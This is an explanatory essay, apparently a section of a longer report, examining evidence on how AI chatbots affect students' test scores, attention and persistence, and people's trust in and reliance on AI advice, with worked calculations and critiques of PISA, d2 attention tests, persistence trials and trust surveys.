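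The gap also varies between countries. Students who drafted with AI at least weekly scored 36 points lower than their peers in New Zealand and 29 points lower in Canada, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao.

### Why one test can't tell cause from effect

PISA tests each student once, so the OECD, unlike Strömberg and colleagues, does not know how well the daily users did before they had chatbots. Three invented situations would all produce the PISA figures:

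| | Daily users' score without AI | Their score in 2025 | Effect of AI | Effect on the overall average if 20% use AI daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lowers scores | 509 | 481 | −28 | −5.6 |
| Weaker students use AI more | 481 | 481 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker students use AI more, and it helps them | 471 | 481 | +10 | +2 |

Schleicher notes that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. Adjusting for family background does little to correct for this, since students from similar families can differ greatly in how hard they find science. Family background may even bias the comparison in the opposite direction, because the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* finds that non-users tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from richer ones.

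The scores of occasional users suggest that the groups differed in ways other than AI use. Students who used AI for summaries or research no more than twice a year scored lower than those who used it monthly or weekly. Such rare use can hardly have done them much harm, so they were probably weaker or less interested students to begin with. The same could be true of daily users.

Among daily AI users, students whose teachers regularly asked them to assess AI-generated information scored 13 points higher than other daily users. Such lessons might teach students to use AI well, but richer students are more likely to get them, so wealth may explain some of the difference.

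The OECD warns that its results do not necessarily mean that AI lowers science scores and may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". This warning is easy to miss in secondhand accounts. For example, Hong (2026), in *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, says PISA found that AI had led to a drop in test scores, then quotes the OECD's warning further down the page.

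### Checking the Chinese estimate against the average

Nearly half of all students use AI every week, so if it lowers their scores, the average should fall too, unless something else is raising it. The OECD's averages can therefore be used to check the loss that Strömberg and colleagues measured in China. The following calculation is rough, and neither they nor the OECD made it.

The Chinese loss in mathematics was 0.84 standard deviations, and losses in some other subjects, such as Chinese, were smaller. A reasonable round figure for a single subject is 0.7. In PISA science, 258 points separate the student at the 10th percentile from the one at the 90th. On a bell curve that distance is about 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is still about 100 points. If the 46% of students who use AI weekly to help them learn had each lost as much as the Chinese users, then

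expected fall in the average = 0.7 × 100 × 0.46 ≈ 32 points

Between 2022 and 2025, PISA scores actually fell by 14 points in reading, 9 in mathematics and about 3 in science. The order of the subjects also doesn't match, because Chinese students lost more in science and mathematics than in Chinese, their own language, while PISA scores fell most in reading and least in science.

If AI had caused the entire fall since 2022, and only weekly users had lost anything, each of them would have lost about 30 points in reading, 20 in mathematics and 7 in science. The mathematics figure is about a quarter of the Chinese loss of 0.84 standard deviations. These figures are upper limits only if scores would otherwise have held steady. If schools had been recovering from the pandemic, AI could have done more harm than the fall in average scores suggests. But for each weekly user to have lost 0.84 standard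 deviations in mathematics because of AI, something else would have had to raise the average by about 30 points, or a year and a half of learning, in three years when scores were already falling.

PISA's own comparison of AI users and non-users has the same problem. Students who used AI for specific tasks scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. If half of all students used it this way and AI had caused the whole gap, the average would have fallen by 10 points. It fell by 3, so part of the gap was probably there before chatbots.

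The average would also include any harm from spillovers, yet it has fallen much less than we would expect from the Chinese study. There are several possible reasons.

**Lighter or better use.** Most of the longer-term users in China seemed to outsource their homework, but a student who tells PISA that they use AI weekly to help them learn may only be asking it to explain photosynthesis. Chinese students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% in their exams, a quarter of the average loss. If OECD students lost only that much, the expected fall would be about 8 points, close to the actual fall in mathematics.

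Some evidence points against this explanation. OECD students reported spending 11% less time on homework in 2025 than in 2022. The Chinese users had cut their homework time by about 30%, and if 46% of OECD students did the same, the average would fall by 14%. So students in OECD countries may be handing over more of their homework to AI than their test scores suggest, though schools may also be setting less of it. Usage logs, or individual students' homework times before and after they started using AI, would help settle the matter.

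Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* reports Pew Research Center surveys in which 13% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. A later survey found that 54% had used some chatbot for schoolwork, though its question covered more products. Many of the students who sat PISA in 2025 had therefore used AI for a year or less. PISA tests skills that students build over many years, so it is more like the Chinese entrance exams than the monthly ones, and losses in the entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size. Chinese AI users who sat an entrance exam in June 2025 had lost about 7% on average. If that figure applied to OECD students, their average score would have fallen by about 11 points.

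If losses are still building up, scores should fall much further by the next round, due in 2029. If students are instead using AI lightly, there is no reason to expect a large fall unless their habits change. Researchers could find out sooner by asking students when they started using AI and comparing those who started in different years, ideally checking their answers against AI companies' records.

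**A different kind of test.** The Chinese exams covered what schools had just taught, and students prepared for them. PISA asks students to work things out from texts, graphs and data, and they don't revise for it. A student who has skipped a month of practice might fail a chemistry test but still be able to read a graph. If this is the main reason the results differ, AI may be reducing what students know more than what they can do with information. Giving the same students both kinds of test would show whether AI users fall behind on one more than the other. PISA also doesn't count towards students' marks, so some of the change in its scores may come from students not trying, which would mean their skills have fallen even less.

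The estimate from China could still be too high. It relies on start dates that students remembered, possibly incorrectly, and PISA can't show whether it is right for their county. Repeating the study elsewhere with logged start dates would be a better check than PISA.

Either light use or recent adoption could explain most of the discrepancy in reading and mathematics, so the Chinese estimate may well be right for the students it covers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to every teenager who uses a chatbot. The science scores are harder to explain because they have hardly moved, although even the smaller estimates imply a fall of about 10 points.

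### Countries that adopted AI faster

Researchers can also compare PISA results between countries. No country's students were using ChatGPT when they took the 2022 test, so the share who used chatbots in 2025 roughly measures how fast each country adopted them. If AI lowers scores, scores should have fallen more in countries where students adopted it faster. The Swedish lead study used the same reasoning to compare areas.

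In the OECD's 2025 data, countries where students use AI more for schoolwork tend to have lower science scores, and differences in AI use account for 16% of the variation between countries. But the OECD suggests that the low scores may have come first, with weaker school systems adopting AI faster to make up for their weakness.

Comparing changes in scores gives the opposite impression. Schleicher lists ten countries and economies where more than 40% of students use AI at least weekly to draft texts. One of them, Vietnam, has no comparable scores for 2022. The other nine are Macao, Thailand, the Philippines, part of Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Singapore, Mongolia and the United Arab Emirates. Their simple average change can be set beside the OECD's, and beside those of Japan and Estonia, where students use AI less:

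| Change, 2022–2025 (points) | Science | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine heavy users | +13 | +4 | +3 |
| OECD average | −3 | −14 | −9 |
| Japan | −9 | −13 | −10 |
| Estonia | +1 | −12 | −2 |

We can't conclude that AI raised scores in the nine countries. Six of them are below the OECD average in science, and some countries with low scores are catching up for other reasons, such as getting more children into good schools. Türkiye's science scores have risen by about 62 points a decade since 2015, so its 18-point gain since 2022 roughly matches that trend. Several of the others were also on a different trend from the OECD's before chatbots arrived, so the parallel-trends assumption fails.

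The comparison has other weaknesses. A national percentage shows how many students draft with AI, but not whether they are copying the answer or improving their own work. Students in different countries may also understand "almost every day" differently. Only one round has taken place since chatbots arrived, so a single unusual year in one country could distort the result. Any effect that reached all countries equally would cancel out.

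Comparing groups within countries avoids some of these problems, and the result at first looks like an effect of AI. Richer students use chatbots more often, and between 2022 and 2025 the reading scores of the most advantaged students in OECD countries fell by 20 points, compared with 4 points for the most disadvantaged. The timing also fits, because the gap between these groups narrowed only after 2022. It was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025, so it must have widened a little before 2022 and then narrowed by about 16 points.

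However, the difference is too large for AI use alone to explain. If the share of regular users were 10 percentage points higher among advantaged students, AI would have to lower each regular user's score by 160 points, or eight years of schooling, to produce a 16-point difference. The pandemic more likely explains at least some of it, since richer families could protect their children from the worst of the disruption at first, and poorer students may have been catching up since.

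A better comparison would use countries, or regions of one country, whose scores had been moving in parallel for several rounds before 2022 and whose students then took up AI at different speeds. Researchers could use annual national tests with a fixed scale to see whether scores began to diverge when AI use did. They would also need yearly figures on how students use AI, but PISA first asked about that in 2025.

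## Attention: concentration tests, test fatigue and giving up

PISA shows that 15-year-olds read less well than they used to. They may have lost skill, or they may be paying less attention to the text. "Attention" covers at least three things. Concentration is how quickly and accurately someone picks out what matters over a few minutes. Stamina is how well they keep this up over a long task. Persistence is whether they keep trying when they get stuck. A pupil might spot misprints quickly but tire halfway through a two-hour exam, or work steadily for two hours but skip every question that looks hard.

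### Crossing out letters

The d2 Test of Attention, which the German psychologist Rolf Brickenkamp published in 1962, measures concentration. It is a sheet of paper with 14 lines of 47 letters, each a *d* or a *p* with a few small dashes above or below it. People have to cross out every *d* that has exactly two dashes. They get 20 seconds per line, usually too little to reach the end, so the whole test takes less than five minutes.

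The main score is the number of letters a person crosses out correctly minus the number they cross out by mistake. Someone with 150 correct letters and 3 mistakes scores 147, which is about average. According to *Physical Activity in the School Setting*, this score is hard to fake. A person who skims to the end of each line will look fast but won't gain any points.

Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig (2023), in *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?*, collected d2 results from 179 studies carried out between 1990 and 2021. The studies covered 21,291 healthy people in 287 separate samples from 32 countries, with more than a third of the samples from Germany. From experiments, they used only results from before the experiment began or from the control group. The test's letters and time limit stayed the same throughout, but in 2010 its publisher began scoring 12 lines instead of 14, so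 they converted every result to a share of the maximum, which gives a fixed-scale score.

Adults' concentration scores rose by about 1.2 points a year on the paper's scale, and children's by about 1.1. The children's trend is less certain, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.6 points a year to a gain of 2.8, compared with a gain of 0.3 to 2.0 for adults. Only the adult rise was statistically significant, so Andrzejewski and colleagues report a gain in adults but not in children, even though the two trends are almost the same.

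Even the adult gain disappeared when the researchers used a method that gives less weight to unusual samples. In the German-speaking countries alone, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. The data are therefore weak evidence that concentration improved, but somewhat better evidence that adults' concentration did not collapse while smartphones spread.

The main score can also hide a change in how people work. Someone with 160 correct letters and 13 mistakes scores 147, the same as someone more careful who gets 150 correct and makes 3 mistakes. Children may have become faster and less careful. Their total errors, which include letters they missed, rose significantly, and they seemed to get through more letters, though that rise could be chance. Andrzejewski and colleagues interpret this as a more impulsive way of taking tests, and suggest that children may think speed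 is a sign of ability or see no reason to try hard when nothing depends on the result. But the rise in errors comes from only about 33 samples, and it disappeared in the German-speaking countries and under the method that gives less weight to unusual samples.

These results are most useful as a baseline, because the last of them date from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Later data are scarce. *Cross-temporal meta-analysis of Trail Making Test performance (1953-2024)*, from the same department at the University of Vienna, reports improved performance on another short test, in which people join numbered and lettered circles in order as fast as they can. Only the last two of its 71 years came after ChatGPT, so it would hardly show an effect of AI.

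Extending the d2 series should be fairly easy. Psychologists and sports scientists still give the test to volunteers for their own purposes, so comparable results will keep accumulating. The main risk is that the mix of volunteers will change. Few of the samples represented a whole population, so if researchers tested mostly athletes in one decade and mostly university students in the next, the difference between the groups could look like a change in attention.

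### Reading in the second hour

Volunteers who know that a test lasts five minutes can probably concentrate for that long even if they rarely do so at home. PISA lasts two hours, which makes it a better test of stamina. Students are randomly assigned test booklets, so some do the reading questions in the first hour and others in the second, after an hour of another subject. The two groups are otherwise equivalent on average, so a difference in their average reading scores can be attributed to the order.

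Suppose in one round the students who took the reading section first averaged 490 points and those who took it second averaged 478. If students in a later round read just as well but tired sooner, the first group would still average about 490, while the second might drop to 460. If students had become worse readers, or less willing to read carefully from the start, both groups would drop by about the same amount and the gap would stay at about 12.

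The real results resemble the case where both groups drop. In an annex to the 2025 results, the OECD reports that students who took the reading test in the second hour scored more than 10 points lower, on average, than those who took it in the first, in every round it compared. The gap did not widen, and in most countries scores fell more between 2018 and 2025 among students who read first. Only Belgium, Kosovo and Lithuania stood out for a larger fall among those who read second.

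The gap between hours may not measure only stamina. If students in some countries simply tired more easily, those countries would tend to have large gaps in every subject, but countries with a large gap in reading did not generally have a large one in mathematics or science. The test students took in the first hour could also affect the gap. In Taiwan, students read better after a mathematics test than after a test of digital learning, while in Finland they read better after the digital learning test.

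The OECD also looked for fatigue within the science test. A quarter of those who took it answered three sets of questions in a rotating order, so the same question came early for some students and late for others. In most countries, students did slightly worse on a question when it came late. The share of correct answers fell by more than 4 percentage points only in Bulgaria, Israel and Thailand. Scores had not fallen more in countries where students tired more in 2025 than in other countries, so the OECD concludes that fatigue does not explain the trend.

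The student questionnaire gave a third check. It contains six statements about school life, three positive and three negative, such as "I make friends easily at school" and "I feel lonely at school". Students who give the same answer to all six, which survey researchers call straightlining, contradict themselves and have probably not read the statements. On average across 23 OECD countries, straightlining was slightly rarer in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The most extreme kind, strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing with all six, rose most in Latvia, from 0.9% to 2.2% of students. Latvia also had the largest fall in reading of any country between 2022 and 2025, at 45 points, but the few extra straightliners can't account for it. Even if each of them had lost 300 points, the national average would have fallen by only about 4.

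### Fast and wrong

One measure of engagement did get worse. The OECD calls a quick, wrong answer "hasty reading", and the share of such answers nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. In Cyprus the share was 24.9%, the highest of any country with data, according to Politis' *PISA 2025 Report Highlights Persistent Education Challenges in Cyprus*.

The reading test opens with simple written statements that measure how quickly and accurately students read. According to the OECD, the share of students who were hasty readers on these statements rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, and the share who were both accurate and fluent fell by about 7 percentage points. Fatigue from the reading test can't be the cause, because these statements come first.

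The best explanation for all of these results is probably that students can still keep working for two hours but are less willing to work through demanding text. Students who decide after one paragraph that a long passage isn't worth the effort will rush it in either hour, which would lower scores in both hours and leave the gap between them unchanged. The same students might still read six short statements about friends and school, so straightlining need not rise. Success rates fell fastest on tasks with long passages, which supports this explanation.

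Within the reading test, scores fell more in the later sections than in the early ones, but general fatigue does not seem to explain this. If students were running out of energy sooner, the scores of those who had already worked for an hour on another subject should have fallen the most, and they did not. The OECD suggests that students' attention, persistence or confidence when facing difficult tasks has declined.

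Some of the rise in hasty answers may also come from a change of tactics. The share of questions students never reached fell over the same period, so some students may now guess at questions they would once have left blank. Hasty answers could be a result of weak reading as well as a cause of low scores, because a student who can't follow a passage gains little by spending more time on it.

In *The Great Reading Recession*, the education writer Hendrick (2026) blames teaching for the decline. The argument is that students are no less capable than before, but schools have taught reading as a set of general skills and neglected knowledge of what the texts are about. Hendrick cites England as evidence, because schools there put more emphasis on knowledge and reading held up. Hendrick also doubts that screens are to blame, because Singapore has the world's best reading scores despite some of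 the heaviest smartphone use. England is some evidence for the argument, though it is only one country. The Singapore evidence is weak, because a country's score can fall and still be the highest, and Singapore's fell by 8 points between 2022 and 2025.

Chatbots can't explain the whole change either, because reading was already getting worse before ChatGPT. To look for an effect of AI, researchers would need to know whether hasty answers rose faster after 2022 and among students who had started using chatbots.

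### Giving up after ten minutes with AI

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of AI on persistence directly in three online trials with 1,222 American adults in all. In each trial, they randomly assigned participants to work on a series of problems either with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 or without AI. They removed the assistant without warning before the last three problems, so everyone did those alone.

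The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone could skip a problem by pressing a button. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, and there was no penalty for a wrong one, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

The first trial used 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Its result is probably too large because the AI group was left with more weak participants than the control group. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying answers. As a result, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

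The second trial fixed this by giving everyone a short test before AI was available. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared when the other group lost the AI. If the disappearance alone made people do worse, both groups should have been affected. The third trial had a similar design but used reading questions from SAT practice papers and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

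| Last three problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI groups solved fewer problems in all three trials, by 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The 0.20 figure is the safest estimate for arithmetic because it comes from the largest trial, which was also the best-designed one on fractions. The rise in skipping in that trial was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people gave up more often rests mainly on the reading trial and the flawed first trial, so it is weaker than the evidence that they did worse.

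In every trial, the difference in skipping was about half the difference in problems solved, so giving up would explain only about half of the AI group's lower scores even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped. They also got more answers wrong. One likely reason is lack of practice, since the control group had just worked through about a dozen fraction problems while many in the AI group had copied the answers. Much of the difference may therefore come from learning the AI group missed rather than ability they lost.

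How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last three problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. All these groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

But that test had only three easy problems and probably missed real differences between people. Those who had AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Neither group had help, so the people who ignored AI were probably better at fractions, or more determined, to begin with. Some of those who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested from the start.

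Liu and colleagues propose two ways AI might reduce persistence. It may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort feels excessive. This would be a shifting baseline in a single person, created in about ten minutes. People who get answers instantly may also never find out what they could have done alone, and so give up on problems within their reach. The researchers tested neither explanation directly, and they didn't ask people how hard the last problems felt or how well they expected to do. Irritation at losing a useful tool could produce the same result. The control group's sidebar only partly rules this out, because they lost nothing useful when it disappeared.

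Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because participants did the last three problems immediately after losing access to the AI. If it came from annoyance or a temporary sense that the work was too slow, it might be gone by the next morning. If it came from missed practice, it would last until they practised. Researchers could find out by giving some participants the last problems immediately, some a day later and some a week later. To learn whether the effect builds up, they would need to repeat the sessions for months, giving some groups answers and others only hints.

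### If everyone's attention changed

Each of these methods would detect some kinds of shared change and miss others:

| Method | Change it would detect | Change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated d2 tests | People concentrate less well for five minutes, whether or not they use AI | People can still concentrate but rarely choose to |
| PISA's gap between hours | Students tire sooner than earlier students did | Students pay less attention from the first minute |
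| PISA's hasty answers | More students rush | Students try less hard in schoolwork that counts towards their marks |
| Liu's trials | AI affects people soon after they use it | People in both groups already persist less than they once did |

The last row matters most once nearly everyone uses AI. Many people in the control groups probably used chatbots in their own lives, so the comparison would not show any persistence that both groups had already lost.

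The control groups could still serve as a baseline. Researchers could give the same fraction problems, without AI, to new samples every few years and record how many people skip them and how long they try first. Because the problems would stay the same, a rising skip rate would be a sign of falling persistence even if everyone used AI by then. The researchers would have to recruit similar people each time and supervise them, since people working at home could secretly ask a chatbot.

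Asking people about their own attention would be much cheaper, but their answers are weak evidence because the standards they judge themselves by can shift too. Comparisons between countries suggest a similar problem. In Schleicher's tables, Colombia is in the top tenth of countries for students' self-rated perseverance and Czechia is in the bottom tenth, yet Czech students scored 76 points higher in science. Perseverance may really differ between the two countries, but their students probably also have different ideas of what counts as persevering.

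Self-reports and behaviour can also move in different directions. Students in most countries reported making less effort on PISA in 2025 than in 2022, but straightlining became slightly less common.

People report more reliably on specific things they have just done. In Liu's second trial, 37 people in the AI group said they had not used the assistant, and the chat records show that 31 of them had sent it no messages. Surveys of attention could ask what someone did during a particular task, such as whether they read a passage to the end, and check the answer against a record. PISA's software already times students' answers, so the OECD could compare how hard each student says they tried with how long they spent on each question.

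## Trust in AI: surveys and tests of reliance as use spreads

Researchers usually measure trust in AI by asking people about it. As with self-reports of attention, the answers are hard to compare over time because people's standards can shift. Researchers can also measure reliance, meaning how far people act on what AI tells them, by giving people wrong advice from an AI and counting how many follow it. Reliance can rise while stated trust falls.

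### Less trust and more use

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne ran the study, with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. In 17 of the countries, the researchers had asked many of the same questions in late 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

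| Average across the 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI systems | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |

Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, including Japan, where it fell from 43% to 21%. The shift in opinion is smaller than these percentages suggest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the overall average fell only from 4.3 to 4.0. The percentage counts everyone who is at least "somewhat willing", so it drops sharply when many people move from "somewhat willing" to neutral.

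We also can't tell from this comparison whether people's trust fell in generative AI, such as chatbots, which was the kind of AI spreading fastest. The researchers asked about AI in general, in healthcare and in human resources at both dates, but added questions about generative AI only in 2024.

In the 2024 survey, people who trusted AI more also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48. Over the two years, however, use rose as trust fell. Both can be true because, as Rose argued about disease, the factors that explain differences between individuals need not explain changes across a whole country.

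Later American surveys look similar. AP-NORC (2026), a public opinion research centre, found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while people remained sceptical of AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June Pew survey in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis and 30% were comfortable. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI would do for patients' health. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. The commercial pollster Morning Consult found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then slipped while use kept rising (Laughlin, *AI Trust Report 2026*).

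Surveys have tracked trust in other people for much longer than trust in AI. Since 1972, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful". The share saying most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over 50 years, and nearly all of that fall came before chatbots. An effect of AI would appear as a change in that trend. The fall has averaged about 0.3 points a year, and a survey of 3,000 people has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If AI doubled the pace, the extra loss would take more than five years to exceed that margin.

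### Why a change in the average is ambiguous

A lower average could mean that AI changed, that the respondents changed, or that "trust" came to mean something else.

AI systems improved a great deal between 2022 and 2024, so stated trust should have risen if people were judging only how well the systems performed. But companies also put AI to new and riskier uses, so respondents in 2024 were judging something different. Answers can shift quickly when the thing being judged changes. AP-NORC also asks about trust in information from US federal agencies, and it used the same question in 2024 and 2026, before and after the presidency changed hands. The share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats.

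Gillespie and colleagues favour the explanation that trust fell because people who used AI more learned about its mistakes and became more careful. If so, the lower trust is more accurate and may even be good news. The survey can't confirm this because each round had different respondents, so it could not track how any one person's trust changed with use.

The meaning of the question may also have changed. People asked about "AI systems" in 2022 might have pictured face recognition or film recommendations, while those asked in late 2024 probably pictured ChatGPT. The word "trust" can also cover more than one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used questionnaire on 1,485 people and found that it measured trust and distrust as two separate attitudes. A person could therefore become both more trusting and more distrustful, which a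 single average would hide. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) divides trust into three components. People with more trust overall used AI more often, but one component was associated with less frequent use when the other two were held constant. Psychologists can check a questionnaire like this for measurement invariance, as they did with the Norwegian army's test, but they can't do this for a poll with one question.

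### Rating the same described cases

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a correction for differences in how people use a scale. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate a few invented people in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates the same descriptions, so if two groups rate them differently, the groups are using the scale differently.

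Suppose a survey asks how much people trust AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). It also describes Ana, who checks every answer a chatbot gives her, and Ben, who checks only the answers that look odd. A typical respondent might give these invented ratings:

| Rating of | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Themselves | 4 | 3 |

The respondent's stated trust fell from 4 to 3 between 2022 and 2026. But they rated themselves the same as Ben in 2022 and above him in 2026, so by a fixed standard their trust has risen. Habits of Ben's that once seemed trusting now seem cautious to the respondent, perhaps because hardly anyone around them checks anything now. The ratings of Ana and Ben reveal this shifting baseline. The simplest version of the correction records only where people place themselves relative to the vignettes, not the numbers they give.

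King and colleagues tested the vignette method on eyesight, where they could check it against an eye chart. The chart showed that Slovak respondents saw much better than Chinese respondents, although their own ratings suggested the opposite. Adjusting the ratings with the vignettes gave the same order as the chart. Harvard's *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a blog post, describes a similar reversal for political influence. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but they were applying a lower standard.

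The method relies on two assumptions, which *Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* sets out. Everyone must understand a vignette as describing the same situation, and people must judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the characters. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested these assumptions on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries and found that neither held in comparisons between countries.

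With AI, the first assumption would probably fail over time, because the same description of Ben implies a bigger risk with a 2022 chatbot than with a current one. A better vignette would give the error rate, for example "a program that gets one answer in ten wrong". The second assumption would fail if people excused their own unchecked answers but not Ben's. Vignettes can only provide a baseline from now on, because researchers can't go back and describe Ben to the people they surveyed in 2022.

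### Planting errors in AI advice

Vignettes correct people's reports of their trust, but someone who sincerely reports checking AI's work may still miss its mistakes. In Gillespie's survey, two in three employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. To measure reliance directly, researchers plant known errors in AI advice and count how many people catch them.

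In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed supposedly AI-written draft replies to patients, some of which contained errors. Doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to handle the errors properly, which implies a sample of only about 20. Doctors caught harmful omissions about as often as false statements (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026).

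Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five larger experiments with 3,132 people in all. They asked about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI model they used got nearly all of these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 812 people, the researchers varied whether AI advice was available and whether participants won or lost 10 cents on each answer:

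| | No AI | AI available | No AI, money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

People with AI were wrong much more often and were much more confident. With money at stake, they consulted it slightly less and answered more accurately, but hardly any more of them admitted that they didn't know. In another experiment, the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, much as summaries do in search results. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

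The experiment exaggerates how often AI misleads people, because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. Newer models answered many of these questions correctly. Participants had no way to know that this AI was unreliable on this subject, and asking it was sensible. More worryingly, the AI also stopped them from saying "I don't know", even though they could see the question was about an obscure detail.

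In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants began with high trust in an AI and lost it only when they saw proof of a mistake. Participants discussed five hard questions about science, logic and probability with an AI, which the researchers had told which answer to argue for. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the AI 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, a difference the researchers don't treat as meaningful.

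The lesson probably applies to the doctors too, since they rarely hear that a reply they approved was wrong. But the questions were deliberately hard, and people would presumably be better at spotting errors in work they know well. Also, the participants in the first of the four experiments were all psychology students.

Each of these tests measures reliance at one date. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier tests that used nutrition advice, medical questions, trivia and mazes, and counted different outcomes, so researchers can't combine them to show a trend. They could start tracking one by repeating a single test. For one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues saved three wrong AI answers to each question. If people in 2030 accepted the same answers more often than people did in 2026, reliance would have risen, and researchers wouldn't need a group of non-users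 for comparison. People forget films, so questions about arithmetic or logic would stay usable for longer.

### Fewer errors and less checking

Even a clear rise in reliance would not settle whether anyone was worse off, because AI is also making fewer mistakes. These numbers are invented:

| | Earlier AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 60% | 85% |
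| Uncaught errors, as a share of all answers | 18% | about 4% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. People have become less vigilant, catching 15% of errors instead of 40%, but they end up with less than a quarter as many wrong answers. This drift is a benefit if judged by average accuracy.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 answers contain a serious error, such as a dangerous dose of a medicine, and that this rate hasn't improved. People used to miss 6 of the 10 and now miss 8.5. Uncaught ordinary errors have fallen by about 1,378 per 10,000 answers, while uncaught serious ones have risen by 2.5, so the change does more harm than good only if a serious error is more than about 550 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A fatal overdose could easily be that much worse than a misspelt name. If the later AI also made serious errors at least 30% less often, fewer would get through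 than before, even with the weaker checking.

People also ask AI more questions as it improves. Someone who used to ask 100 questions a month accepted 18 wrong answers each month. If they now ask 1,000, they accept about 42, although each answer is more reliable.

If people had kept their old vigilance while AI improved, only 3% of answers would be uncaught errors instead of about 4%. But checking takes time, so doing less of it can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which checking a financial summary takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking every summary saves time only if more than 4.5% of them contain an error. At the earlier AI's error rate of 30%, skipping the check would be reckless, but at 5% checking barely saves time. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, so it helps judge when checking is worthwhile but is not evidence of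 what people do.

People deciding whether to check AI's work can still leave out the harm to others. A doctor who skips the check saves time at the patient's risk. This seems the most likely source of real harm in the example, because serious errors are too rare for the doctor to learn from and the patient didn't choose to rely on AI.

People may also miss more errors without deciding to check less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate. To separate inattention from inability, researchers could run the planted-error test with and without a warning that some answers are wrong. People who catch the errors only after the warning had stopped looking for them. Those who still miss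 them may have lost reserve skill, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did, and would be unable to check even if the stakes justified it.

### Trust between people

AI could also change how much people trust one another, even if they use it well. A quarter to a third of the students in Gillespie's survey said AI had reduced communication and collaboration with teachers and classmates, and a similar share thought teachers and classmates trusted students less because of AI. About half of the Americans in Yam and colleagues' survey expected AI to damage the relationship between patients and doctors. The illusion of moral decline gives good reason to doubt these impressions and predictions.

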